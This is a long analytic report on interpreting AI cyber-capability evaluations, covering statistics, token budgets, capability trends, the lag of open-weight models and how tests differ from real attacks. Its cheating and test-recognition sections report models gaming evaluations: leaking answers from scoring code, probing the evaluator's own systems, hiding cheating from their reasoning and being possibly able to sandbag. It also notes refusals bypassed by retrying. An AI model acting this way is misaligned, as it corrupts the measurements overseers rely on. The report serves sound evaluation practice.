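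For small numbers of attempts, the exact binomial method is a cautious way to calculate a confidence interval. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, which gives a 95% interval of about 7% to 65%. The method finds each end of the interval separately. If the model's underlying success rate were 6.7%, it would succeed three or more times in ten only 2.5% of the time. If the rate were 65.2%, it would succeed three times or fewer only 2.5% of the time.

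The calculation is shorter when every attempt succeeds. An agent with success rate *p* solves a range twelve times in a row with probability *p*¹². Setting *p*¹² equal to 0.025 gives *p* = 0.735, so the interval for 12 out of 12 runs from about 74% to 100%.

| Result and month of publication | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, April 2026: 3 of 10 | 30% | 7% to 65% |
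| Newer version on the same range, May 2026: 6 of 10 | 60% | 26% to 88% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, December 2026: 12 of 12 | 100% | 74% to 100% |

The model's successes on The Last Ones doubled between April and May, from 3 in 10 attempts to 6 in 10, but this is weak evidence of any difference between the two versions. Fisher's exact test takes the nine successes in twenty attempts as fixed and calculates how often a random shuffle would divide them between two groups of ten at least as unevenly as 3 and 6. That happens about 37% of the time (p = 0.37), and by convention researchers start to take a difference seriously when p falls below 0.05. The newer version would have needed nine successes in its ten attempts to reach that level, because eight would have given a p of 0.07. Thirty attempts with each version would also have been enough at the same success rates, since 9 successes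 against 18 gives a p of about 0.04. The newer version may well be better, and its completion of Cooling Tower suggests that it is.

Percentages without counts hide this problem. Digital Watch reports that GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of AISI's expert tasks and Mythos Preview 68.6%. It gives 52.4% and 48.6% for two other models. All four rates are consistent with 105 attempts per model, such as five attempts at each of 21 tasks. If that is the right number, GPT-5.5 succeeded 75 times and Mythos Preview 72 times, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about three times in four.

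Readers should also look for attempts missing from the count. GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy in 11 of 11 completed runs, which puts the lower end of its interval at 72%. An infrastructure fault interrupted a twelfth run, and counting that run as a failure would reduce the lower end to 62%. The fault was a good reason to leave the run out, but evaluators who drop runs without giving a reason can produce almost any rate they like. Uneven numbers of attempts are also a warning sign. On The Last Ones, AISI ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 fifteen times up to 10 million tokens but only five times up to 100 million, so that model's curve is much less certain beyond 10 million tokens.

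### The number of different tasks

The interval for GPT-6.2 Astra describes how reliably the model solves Zero Energy, not how many company networks it could compromise, because AISI ran the model twelve times on the same network. Another run on that network would add almost no evidence about how the model would perform on others.

To estimate the success rate on other networks, a statistician would count networks rather than runs. That gives one success out of one, with an exact 95% confidence interval of 2.5% to 100%. Even this interval understates the uncertainty, because it assumes that AISI picked Zero Energy at random from all the networks of interest, when in fact AISI designed it. Any claim about other networks has to rest on an argument about how closely they resemble this one.

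The fault is easy to spot in a report with many runs, few tasks and a narrow margin of error. AISI avoids it when estimating time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. To find the margin of error, AISI draws a random sample of its tasks, then a random sample of the runs on each task, recalculates the horizon, and repeats the process 1,000 times. The spread of the results reflects both chance variation between runs and the choice of tasks.

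The method cannot make up for a shortage of tasks. AISI had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. If these six were a random sample of long tasks, the interval for the share of long tasks that the model could complete would be 54% to 100%, and running each task another hundred times would not narrow it.

In a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) recommend statistical models that estimate how difficult each test item is and how much of the variation in scores comes from each source. They distinguish a language model's accuracy on a fixed benchmark from its accuracy on the wider class of questions the benchmark represents. They illustrate the approach with results from 22 language models on three question-and-answer benchmarks. These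 benchmarks have far more items than a cyber range programme has networks, so the approach will help more with large sets of short cyber tasks than with ranges.

### How hard the evaluators tried

Elicitation is the effort evaluators make to get a model's best performance. Capable models score low when elicitation is poor, and the main reason is often that the token budget is too small. AISI allows 100 million tokens on its ranges but only 2.5 million on the short tasks it uses for trend estimates. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the short-task budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, with the same models and tasks, lengthens the estimated time horizon of the most advanced models from roughly 2 hours to 14.

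AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, based on work with Irregular, reports that each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is between four and five doublings, at five or six points each. A developer with a danger threshold of 20% would clear this model if it tested with the smaller budget and restrict it if it tested with the larger one.

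A low token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI found that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work, and billions for a week's. No model completed The Last Ones, a range that would take an expert about 20 hours, until AISI allowed at least 30 million tokens. If AISI had set the limit at 2.5 million, every model would have scored zero, and a reader might have concluded that none of them could attack a company network.

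The token budget is too small if the score is still rising at the cap, or if many failed runs end because they run out of tokens. Evaluators can plot the score against the budget to see whether the curve has levelled off. They can also divide the cost of all attempts by the number of successes. AISI expects this cost per success to fall as the budget grows, then rise once the extra tokens only prolong runs that would fail anyway. Larger budgets need not be expensive for an attacker. AISI's average run at 50 million tokens cost about $10. Evaluators spend more because they repeat many tasks many times, which an attacker with one target doesn't have to do.

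The scaffold also affects the score. AISI uses a simple scaffold for its trend estimates, and this lowers scores, as the low token cap does. For its tests with large budgets, it added a tool that condenses the record of the model's earlier work, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once and would otherwise lose track of what it had tried. AISI could not say exactly how much of the improvement came from the scaffold rather than the models. When a scaffold causes failures, the transcripts tend to show an agent that repeats itself, forgets a password it has already found, or sends commands that its tools can't read.

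Safeguards can lower a score too, because a model that refuses to attempt a task fails it. In an early review of 6,390 transcripts from its own tests, AISI found refusals and faulty tools among the problems. Both would count as failures in a summary score, although neither shows that the model lacked the skill. For some tests, AISI has the filters switched off and allows internet access, to match what a capable human attacker could do. A ranking that mixes scores with and without safeguards is unsound. The same check applies to developers' own figures. OpenAI states that its published exploit results for GPT-6 Astra came from a special access setting called Daybreak Blue, not from the default version.

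### Why a failure is weaker evidence than a success

A model is very unlikely to take over a network by luck, so even one genuine success shows that it can do so under the test conditions. AISI and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) applied this reasoning to Kimi K3, an open-weight model that completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts. In a joint assessment published by NIST, they concluded that the model is capable of attacking small, weakly defended company networks once it has initial access. Its success rate remains very uncertain, with an interval from below 1% to about 45%, but they claimed only that Kimi K3 is capable of such attacks, not that it succeeds at a particular rate.

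A model may fail because it lacks the ability, or because it ran out of tokens, refused, struggled with its tools, or was unlucky. Ten failures in ten attempts are compatible with an underlying success rate of up to 31%. At that rate, an attacker who made ten attempts would have about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts were independent and the defenders did not react to the early ones. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure on Zero Energy is therefore good evidence that it is weaker than the two Astra models in AISI's set-up, but poor evidence that nobody could get it to succeed.

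AISI relied on this asymmetry when it wrote that the Zero Energy findings "should be read as a floor, not a ceiling", in a blog post quoted by The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Because of the misconfigured router, that floor applies only to the network as AISI ran it, not as AISI designed it.

### Cheating

The argument from a single success holds only if the success is genuine. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as an action outside the task's scope, or against its rules, that reaches the goal by a shortcut the task should not permit. The label does not imply that the model meant to deceive anyone. The boundary can look strange in cyber tests, where the agent's job is to break into things. The agent may attack the target, but it may not attack the computer running the test or make the scoring software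 leak the answer.

Every model that AISI checked tried to cheat in some runs without being prompted to. The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder. These figures include failed attempts, and AISI regards them as minimums because its automated monitor may have missed some attempts. More capable models did not cheat more often, and AISI concluded that the details of a model's training matter more than its capability.

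Models sometimes cheat by looking up the answer. CAISI searched its old transcripts and found that models had used the internet to find walkthroughs and answers for capture-the-flag tasks. NIST notes that METR had earlier seen models alter the tests or the scoring code, and that Scale AI, a company that also tests models, had caught them searching for answers to benchmark questions. Internet access makes a test more like a real attack, but it also lets the agent look up answers. AISI ran Zero Energy offline, which rules out this kind of cheating.

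A suspicious success often lacks the steps that should have led to it. The agent may produce the hidden string without ever having opened the machine that held it, or solve a hard task in a few commands after failing easier ones. Asking the model whether it cheated is unreliable. When AISI asked models about their behaviour, they did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. The models' written working was also unreliable, since it often didn't mention the cheating. In some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

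The last thing to check is the record of what the agent did. AISI combines an automated monitor with manual review of the transcripts behind its published results, and says that, to the best of its knowledge, undetected cheating has not inflated those results. CAISI had too many transcripts to read them all. Its *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes giving AI reviewers a list of known kinds of cheating for each benchmark, with examples of what to include and exclude. AI reviewers can search thousands of transcripts, but people still need to check their findings and, above all, read the transcript of any rare success that supports an important claim.

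### METR's three answers for GPT-5.6 Sol

Evaluators who find cheating still have to decide how to count it. METR (2026) faced this problem in June when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its suite of software tasks. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others it submitted unfinished work containing code to reveal what the hidden tests were checking. METR got three very different estimates of the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time.

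| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Assumption about the runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | The model could not have done the task honestly |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | The remaining runs represent the whole suite |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None given | Cheating shows the ability that the task was meant to measure |

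METR normally counts cheating as failure. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the resulting estimate of 11.3 hours put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos. This figure may be too low, because a model that cheats on a task might have solved it honestly without the shortcut. Leaving out the runs with cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, and the upper end of the resulting interval was 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. Counting cheating as success gives a figure far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks.

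METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement. It concluded from other evidence, including benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend, that the model was not far beyond its rivals in software work. Readers would not have known any of this if METR had published only the figure of 11.3 hours.

Another reason not to count cheating only as failure in a cyber test is that an agent that breaks into the scoring system has still broken into a computer system, which a security team would want to know about. The evaluator should leave such a run out of the score for the intended task and report it separately as a finding. Closing the loophole and rerunning the task takes time, but it is better than any of METR's three treatments. Clearer rules may also help, since METR believes the wording of instructions affects how often models cheat.

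METR also disclosed that it had signed a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the post before publication. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on confidential information. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

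### Contamination, faulty tasks and models that recognise a test

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes the test tasks or their solutions. The agent breaks no rule, and its transcript may look like skilled work. The usual sign is a much lower score on new tasks of the same kind. OpenAI suspected contamination after GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, so it built a new version from 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. On the new version, Astra managed to run code of its own choosing much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, so memorised solutions are unlikely to explain its lead over the older model.

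The new test also produced stronger evidence of real skill than the perfect score had. Astra found and used two flaws that were not publicly known, so it could not have memorised published solutions to them. Another remedy is to keep the test data secret. *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* (Bordoloi, 2026) describes a programme that tests models on data their developers have not seen, though it began with image analysis, not cyber tasks.

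A faulty task can raise or lower the score. AISI accidentally misconfigured one cyber task so that nobody could solve it. According to AISI, the model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's own systems, which set off a security alert. A summary table would have shown only a failed task. On Zero Energy, the router fault made the task easier. Evaluators can find such faults by having a person solve each task before testing begins, and by looking closely at any task that every model fails or that weak models pass. A newer model doing worse than its predecessor is also worth investigating, but it is not proof of a fault, since AISI found that this happens on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

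Models that recognise a test are harder to deal with. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the test environment, and in a separate experiment AISI found that an agent in an isolated environment could identify AISI by name and infer the identity of one of its operators. A model that knows it is being tested might deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging, and so score too low. It might also attack a network it takes for a simulation more readily than a real company's, and its score would then overstate what it would do for a criminal. Erratic failures on easy tasks may be a sign of sandbagging, but they may equally come from a bad scaffold. Sandbagging leaves no sign as clear as the copied answer that reveals cheating, so evaluators should report any evidence that the model recognised the test and treat a low score from such a model with extra caution.

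### What evaluators should disclose

No settled international standard yet covers all these checks for agents. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until 31 March 2026 on NIST AI 800-2, a draft guide to testing language models. In July, NAAIMES (2026), an international network for AI measurement that includes AISI, published a best-practice document that does not cover agent evaluations or the interpretation of results. For agents, it refers evaluators to the NIST draft and a METR protocol, among other sources. AISI has called for evaluators to publish their limits on tokens, turns, cost and time, which some organisations already do.

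For a reader to make the checks described here, an evaluator must disclose:

- **Counts:** the number of attempts and successes for each model, any runs left out, and the reasons
- **Tasks:** how many different tasks or networks the test used, and how the evaluators chose them
- **Model and limits:** the exact model version, the limits on tokens, turns, cost and time, and whether the score was still rising at those limits
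- **Set-up:** the scaffold, tools, internet access, any human help, and which safeguards were on
- **Scoring:** what counted as success, how the evaluators looked for cheating, and the score under each reasonable way of counting it
- **Known problems:** possible contamination, faulty tasks, refusals, and signs that the model recognised the test
- **Independence:** who paid for the test, and who could change or block the published account

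## Reading the trend and the time left to prepare

Even a sound score describes one model at one time, and the people who use it are often planning for a later date. A security team can install a patch in an afternoon, but replacing a hospital's old records system means finding the money, choosing a supplier, moving the data and training the staff. If the hospital starts in December 2026 and the work takes 18 months, the old system has to withstand attacks until June 2028, and the new one will face the AI models available then. The hospital's managers therefore need to know how fast models are improving, and how long a capability takes to spread from a few closely controlled models to ones that anyone can run.

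### How AISI builds a cyber time horizon

AISI tracks the rate of improvement with time horizons. It starts with its suite of self-contained tasks, in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a target system, and assigns each task a length based on how long it would take a human expert. AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and relies on experts' estimates for the rest.

Each model then attempts the tasks with a cap of 2.5 million tokens. AISI uses the model's success rates on tasks of different lengths to estimate its horizon, the task length at which it would succeed 80% of the time. Finally, AISI plots horizon against time for the models that were the most capable of their day and fits an exponential curve, which doubles over equal intervals.

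This method assumes that tasks that take people longer are harder for models, which is only roughly true. Models struggle with some tasks that people finish quickly, and they easily complete others that people find hard. AISI uses human timings anyway because it considers them more objective than the alternatives.

The fitted curve has a simple formula:

*H*(*t*) = *H*₀ × 2^(*t*/*D*)

*H*₀ is the horizon at the start, *t* is the number of months since then, and *D* is the doubling time in months. AISI has published two values of *D*, 8 months and 4.7 months. It put the horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 16 minutes. If *D* is 8, that horizon doubles 1.5 times in a year, growing by a factor of 2.83 to about 45 minutes. If *D* is 4.7, it doubles about 2.55 times in a year, growing by a factor of 5.87 to about 94 minutes.

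| Time since the 16-minute horizon | Doubling every 8 months | Doubling every 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 45 minutes | 94 minutes |
| 18 months | 76 minutes | 3.8 hours |
| 2 years | 2.1 hours | 9.2 hours |

The two answers differ by a factor of two after one year and by more than four after two years, so an error in the doubling time matters more the further ahead decision makers plan. The table illustrates the arithmetic and is not a forecast. AISI also describes its own curve as neither a prediction nor a fixed law. AISI ranks Sonnet 4.5 below the best cyber models, so the best models' horizon was probably longer than 16 minutes.

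### The models that beat both trends

*Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a December 2025 press release from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, put the doubling time for some cyber tasks at roughly eight months. By February 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) had an internal estimate of 4.7 months. It measured this from late 2024, when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering. AISI didn't publish the new estimate until May, so for about three months anyone planning from the eight-month figure was using a much slower rate than AISI's latest estimate.

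By May the faster estimate also looked too slow, because Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded both trends. Going from Sonnet 4.5's 16-minute horizon to eight hours takes just under five doublings. Counting from Sonnet 4.5's release in September 2025, a model would reach eight hours around the end of 2028 at the slower rate and in late summer 2027 at the faster one. If the best model of September 2025 already had twice Sonnet 4.5's horizon, each date comes one doubling time earlier, in spring 2028 and spring 2027. But by May 2026 Mythos Preview was already solving every task of eight hours or longer in AISI's suite. GPT-5.5 was solving all but one, and it solved that one once AISI removed the token cap.

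The latest results are weak evidence for a new trend line. An increase from 16 minutes to eight hours in about seven months would mean a doubling every six weeks or so, but that estimate uses only two points, and the second is near the upper limit of what the test can measure. The longest task in the suite takes an expert 12 hours, so the suite can't distinguish a model with a horizon of 20 hours from one with a horizon of 200. AISI could not tell whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

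The same ceiling would hide a slowdown. After Zero Energy, AISI wrote that there was "currently no evidence to suggest" that the acceleration would slow, according to The Straits Times. That is true, but neither a suite on which the best models score nearly 100% nor a range that both Astra models solve every time could have produced such evidence. A slowdown would show only on tests that the best models still often fail.

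### Which conclusions survive the weaknesses

AISI says the main weaknesses in its trend are that it has only six tasks of eight hours or more, few human timings for those six, and few models to fit the curve to.

The trend is based on a small number of models, but it doesn't depend heavily on any one of them. When AISI removed any single model from the data before Mythos Preview, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. At those rates, a 16-minute horizon would grow to between 84 and 122 minutes after a year, well above the 45 minutes implied by the older estimate.

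If experts overestimated the human time for every task by the same proportion, every horizon would be too long, but the doubling time would still be right because it depends only on the ratio between horizons. If they overestimated only the long tasks, progress would look faster than it was, but the effect on dates would be limited. For example, if the tasks listed at eight hours really take four, that removes one doubling, so at the faster rate a model would reach a true eight hours less than five months later than the trend suggests.

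The shortage of long tasks is more serious for the newest models, since their horizons depend almost entirely on those six. A different six might have been much harder for an AI model. But the token cap probably makes progress look slower than it is, because AISI finds that recent models gain more than older ones from a larger token budget.

METR's software engineering tests provide a partial check on AISI's trend. Applying the same 80% threshold to METR's results, AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024, or 4 months with Mythos Preview included. METR uses different tasks, so a mistake in the length of AISI's tasks can't explain the agreement. But both organisations test many of the same models, so their agreement about the past is weak evidence that the next generation will continue the trend.

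Even with these caveats, the length of cyber task a leading model can complete has been doubling over months, not years. The drop in doubling time from 8 months to 4.7 is less certain, because AISI had even fewer models for its earlier estimates. Decision makers can't use the trend to predict when a particular capability will arrive or how a model would perform against a defended network. The hospital's managers can safely reject a plan that relies on the attack tools of 2028 resembling today's, but they can't use the trend to choose between finishing in March and in June.

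### The lag between closed and open-weight models

A capability becomes much harder to control once an open-weight model has it. The developer of a closed model can watch how customers use it, block dangerous requests, ban accounts, improve safeguards that people get around, and withdraw the model. A developer that publishes the model's weights, or parameters, permanently loses these options. Training a model to refuse harmful requests still has some effect after release, but people who have the weights can often reverse that training. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, refused some of AISI's tasks, the testers got past the refusals by trying again a few times.

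AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, measures the lag by matching each open-weight model with an earlier closed model that performed about as well and counting the months between their releases. GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model at the time, came out in June. On short tasks it matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On The Last Ones it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. AISI therefore put the lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

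The lag varied more between tests than the estimated range suggests. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on short tasks, but on The Last Ones it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that was not among the leaders, so its lag there was more than seven months. AISI puts more trust in the short tasks because it has many more of them. It made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. The open models were also cheaper. A cyber range attempt of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

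Later in July, results for Kimi K3 showed how much the estimated lag depends on the measure. In its joint assessment with AISI, CAISI (2026) reported that the model reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average. Opus 4.6 had averaged 16, which suggests a lag of about five months. Kimi K3's one complete attack came only three months after Mythos Preview's first. But on ExploitBench, Kimi K3 did not run code of its own choosing on any of the 41 tasks, while the leading closed models did so on 20 on average. The gap was therefore wider for an organisation worried about new exploits than for one worried about intruders moving through a weak network.

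A shorter lag doesn't necessarily mean that open models are catching up in ability. If leading models double their horizon every *D* months and open models are *L* months behind, the leaders' horizon is 2^(*L*/*D*) times as long. With the 2025 lag of 6 to 10 months and a doubling time of 8 months, that ratio is between 1.7 and 2.4. With the 2026 lag of 4 to 7 months and a doubling time of 4.7 months, it is between 1.8 and 2.8. The gap in task length may therefore have stayed the same or grown even though the lag shrank, because the leaders were improving faster.

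### When open models may reach Astra's level

AISI regards the lag between closed and open models as preparation time, in which defenders can use the strongest closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar models without safeguards. Help Net Security reports that in December the NCSC's Peter Haigh concluded, based on a lag of 4 to 6 months, that open models would probably have capabilities comparable to Astra's during 2027. AISI's July estimate of the lag was 4 to 7 months.

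OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, according to the Indian news outlet Mathrubhumi, and released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, according to Diario TI. Adding the lag to each date gives the following results.

| Assumed lag | Open model matches GPT-6 Astra | Open model matches GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | January 2027 | Mid-March 2027 |
| 6 months | March 2027 | Mid-May 2027 |
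| 7 months | April 2027 | Mid-June 2027 |
| 10 months, the longest in 2025 | July 2027 | Mid-September 2027 |

Haigh's estimate of "during 2027" is more cautious than his own figures, which imply the first half of the year. His caution is sensible, because AISI measured the lag using open models that matched closed ones from before Mythos Preview, and warned that the result does not predict whether open models will reproduce the larger jumps since then. Even if the lag for Astra grew to a full year, both matches would still fall in 2027.

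The preparation time may be shorter than the lag between closed and open models, because a skilled attacker might misuse a closed model before any open one catches up. According to DSIT's press release, testers could bypass the safeguards of every system AISI had examined, although the time they needed to find a general method had risen from minutes to several hours between two generations of models. The preparation time is also worth less to defenders who can't get the best models. In May 2025 the NCSC saw only a "remote chance" that everyone would have access to AI for cyber defence by 2027.

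All of these dates fall well before June 2028, so the hospital's managers can't expect to finish replacing the old system before open models reach Astra's level. In the meantime, they need to isolate the old system or take it off the internet.

### How official forecasts have fared

NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published in January 2024, covered the following two years. NCSC judged that more advanced uses of AI in cyber operations were "unlikely to be realised before 2025". Assuming no major breakthrough in AI, it expected AI to give skilled attackers minimal help in moving from machine to machine inside a network, and novices none. AISI's tests are broadly consistent with this forecast, though they can't show what hostile states were doing in secret. No model completed The Last Ones, which requires that kind of movement, until April 2026, about three months after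 the forecast period ended.

The next forecast is harder to score. NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, says the "development of fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks is unlikely to 2027" and that skilled people "will need to remain in the loop". Because the forecast is only that such attacks are "unlikely", a single one would not prove it wrong. The assessment also doesn't define "advanced" or "end-to-end".

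On Zero Energy, two models took over the most sensitive part of a hardened network without human direction. They started inside the network and faced no human defenders, so this was not a complete attack. Infosecurity Magazine quotes Haigh's warning that the results do not prove that AI can "reliably compromise any hardened organization today". The compromise of Hugging Face in July 2026 comes closer, because OpenAI's models broke into a real company without anyone telling them to. But they did so during a test, and no criminal or state was using them. The Straits Times mentions recent "AI-assisted" attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. That description could mean that skilled people directed the work, as the NCSC had predicted.

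The 2025 judgement has therefore not clearly failed as a forecast of what hostile groups would do. Its claim that skilled people would need to stay in the loop has held up less well, since by late 2026 a model could do much of the work of an advanced intrusion from a single written objective. A company that took the forecast as a reason to put off preparing for automated attacks until after 2027 would have lost time it needed. The NCSC warned in the same document that "technical surprise is likely", and Haigh now advises organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier, which includes the NCSC's own assessment, as probably out of date.

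AISI made a more precise forecast, and it was wrong. It predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, and Engadget quotes its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, as saying "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." GPT-6 Astra was probably already on sale when AISI finished the range, because AISI began its harder ranges after April and this one took five months to build, so it is very unlikely to have been ready before September. The misconfigured router makes the miss less clear-cut, because the models solved an easier network than the one AISI had made its prediction about. Still, the miss fits a pattern, as cursdeguvernare.ro reports that AISI kept revising its forecasts upwards during 2026 and progress still exceeded them.

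When AISI's recent forecasts have been wrong, they have always predicted slower progress than occurred, whereas unbiased forecasts should miss in both directions. There are only a few of these misses, and the next could go the other way, particularly if open models struggle to match Astra. But preparing too late would do more harm than preparing too early. If the hospital isolates its old records system by January 2027 and no open model reaches Astra's level until December, its staff will have had eleven months of unnecessary inconvenience. If it waits until December and such a model arrives in January, the system will have been exposed for most of a year.

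## What separates a test from a real attack

If open models reach Astra's level in 2027, anyone who wants to attack a hospital will be able to run a model that capable. The attack may still fail, because a real attacker has to do several things that evaluators do for the agent or leave out of the test. Mathur quotes the barriers AISI listed after Zero Energy: the safeguards on deployed models, the need for initial access, and the need to "avoid or outpace" detection and any security team. Other differences help the attacker, so readers can't correct a test score by subtracting a fixed amount.

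| Difference | Usual test conditions | Attacks look |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Agent starts inside the network | Easier than they are |
| Detection | Alarms cost the agent little or nothing | Easier |
| Human response | Nobody fights back | Easier |
| Size and disorder | Small, tidy network | Easier or harder |
| Cloud identity systems | Company runs its own login system | Unclear |
| Safeguards | Off | Easier, if the attacker needs a closed model |
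| Attack infrastructure | Evaluators supply it | Easier |
| Choice of target | One fixed network | Harder, if the attacker will take any victim |
| Money or damage | Test ends once the agent has control | Easier |

### Getting in

AISI's agents start inside the network, which is a fair test of what a dishonest employee or a criminal with a stolen password could achieve, but other attackers first have to gain access.

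The best evidence on how well a model might do this comes from Irregular's FrontierCyber challenges, which use real products with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. In one, Astra found a previously unknown flaw in a widely used open-source database system that would let anyone who could reach a vulnerable server run commands on it. An outsider could have used the flaw to get a foothold in a company that had left such a server open to the internet.

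A single flaw may not be enough to break into a computer. Astra broke into the part of a common web browser that runs JavaScript, but Irregular had turned off the browser's sandbox, which isolates web pages from the rest of the computer. An attacker targeting a browser with ordinary settings would need a second flaw to escape the sandbox.

Tests show even less about an agent's ability to deceive people, which many intruders rely on to get in. A simulated network has no employees to open a misleading email, so an agent's skill at writing one doesn't affect its score.

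### Staying unnoticed

AISI's early ranges had no penalties for setting off alerts, so an agent could try thousands of passwords. On a real network, that many attempts could end the attack within minutes.

Irregular tests stealth separately, in a suite of 22 short challenges covering three fields. Astra's average success rate was 100% in network attack simulation, up from Sol's 94%, and 100% in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 85%. In evasion, which means operating without being caught by defensive tools, Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%. Astra never solved two of the 22 challenges, and both must have been evasion challenges because it never failed in the other two fields.

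Irregular doesn't state how many of the 22 challenges test evasion or how often it ran each one, so the margin of error on the 52% is unknown and probably wide. The figure also doesn't measure the chance of crossing a whole network unnoticed, because a long intrusion gives defenders many opportunities to spot it, although an alert helps only if someone reads it. Still, evasion was the only field in which the newer model had not improved.

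Irregular concluded that Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets", but did not define "fully hardened". Astra did solve Zero Energy, which was also hardened. Both findings can be true, because Zero Energy had strong controls but also weaknesses that nobody had noticed, whereas the hardest of Irregular's targets may have had none that Astra could find. OpenAI's definition of Critical cyber capability also uses "hardened", so a reader who sees the word in a finding needs to ask which controls were in place.

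### When someone fights back

*Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents in place of the human defenders that AISI's ranges lacked. The attacker was always Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to imitate one of five state-backed hacking groups. The defender was either the same model or a much smaller one, alias2-mini, and had 30 minutes to prepare before the attack. The study used two simulated networks, one modelled on a technology company and the other on a military exercise. It ran each of the 20 combinations of group, defender and network once.

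By the researchers' count, the attacker won all ten experiments on the company network and none of the ten on the military one. A better defender limited the damage but did not change who won. On the company network, the attacker took an average of 4.6 machines against Opus and 9.8 against alias2-mini.

Preparation helped the defender more than early detection did. In the fastest case, the defender noticed the attacker after about 8 minutes and still lost 12 machines, including its own. In three of the ten company experiments, it never noticed the attacker. The defender contained the attacker when it had changed the default passwords on its security tools before the attack. When it had not, the attacker took over those tools. The military network was divided into sections with strict barriers between them, and the attackers mostly got no further than its edge.

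The ten-to-nil split between the networks is less clear-cut than the score, because two of the results fit neither of the researchers' definitions. They define a compromise as control of the domain (the central system of accounts) or of at least three machines, and a successful defence as losing no more than one machine. In one company experiment the attacker took control of only two firewalls, which the researchers counted as a compromise. In one military experiment it took control of two machines after the defender's session had ended, which they counted as a defence.

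A bigger problem with reading these results as evidence about defenders is that the study had no undefended runs for comparison. In the team's earlier work on the same two networks, an agent with no opponent needed about 4 hours to compromise the company network and about 48 hours to compromise the military one. The attackers in the new experiments had five and a half hours, so most of them might have failed on the military network even with nobody defending it. The researchers answer that these attackers had exhausted their approaches long before the time limit. That may be true, but the earlier agent did eventually compromise the military network, and GPT-6 Astra's median time on Zero Energy was 42.6 hours.

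With only two networks, the study also can't show how often barriers between sections would stop an agent elsewhere, but it suggests that an organisation with weak internal passwords and barriers shouldn't rely on catching an intruder quickly. It can't show how human defenders would have done. People need sleep, but they know their own network and can phone a colleague to check whether a strange login is legitimate.

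Most of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, the company that makes alias2-mini. Their paper reports that AI defenders in earlier experiments reduced attackers' success rates *by* 0 to 55%, which means the least effective defence made no difference. The company's marketing page, *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense*, reports that success rates fell *to* between 0% and 55%, which would mean the most effective defence stopped every attack.

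### Larger, messier and cloud-based networks

Real networks contain forgotten servers, unfinished upgrades and exceptions made for senior managers, which give an agent more weaknesses to find and more false leads to follow.

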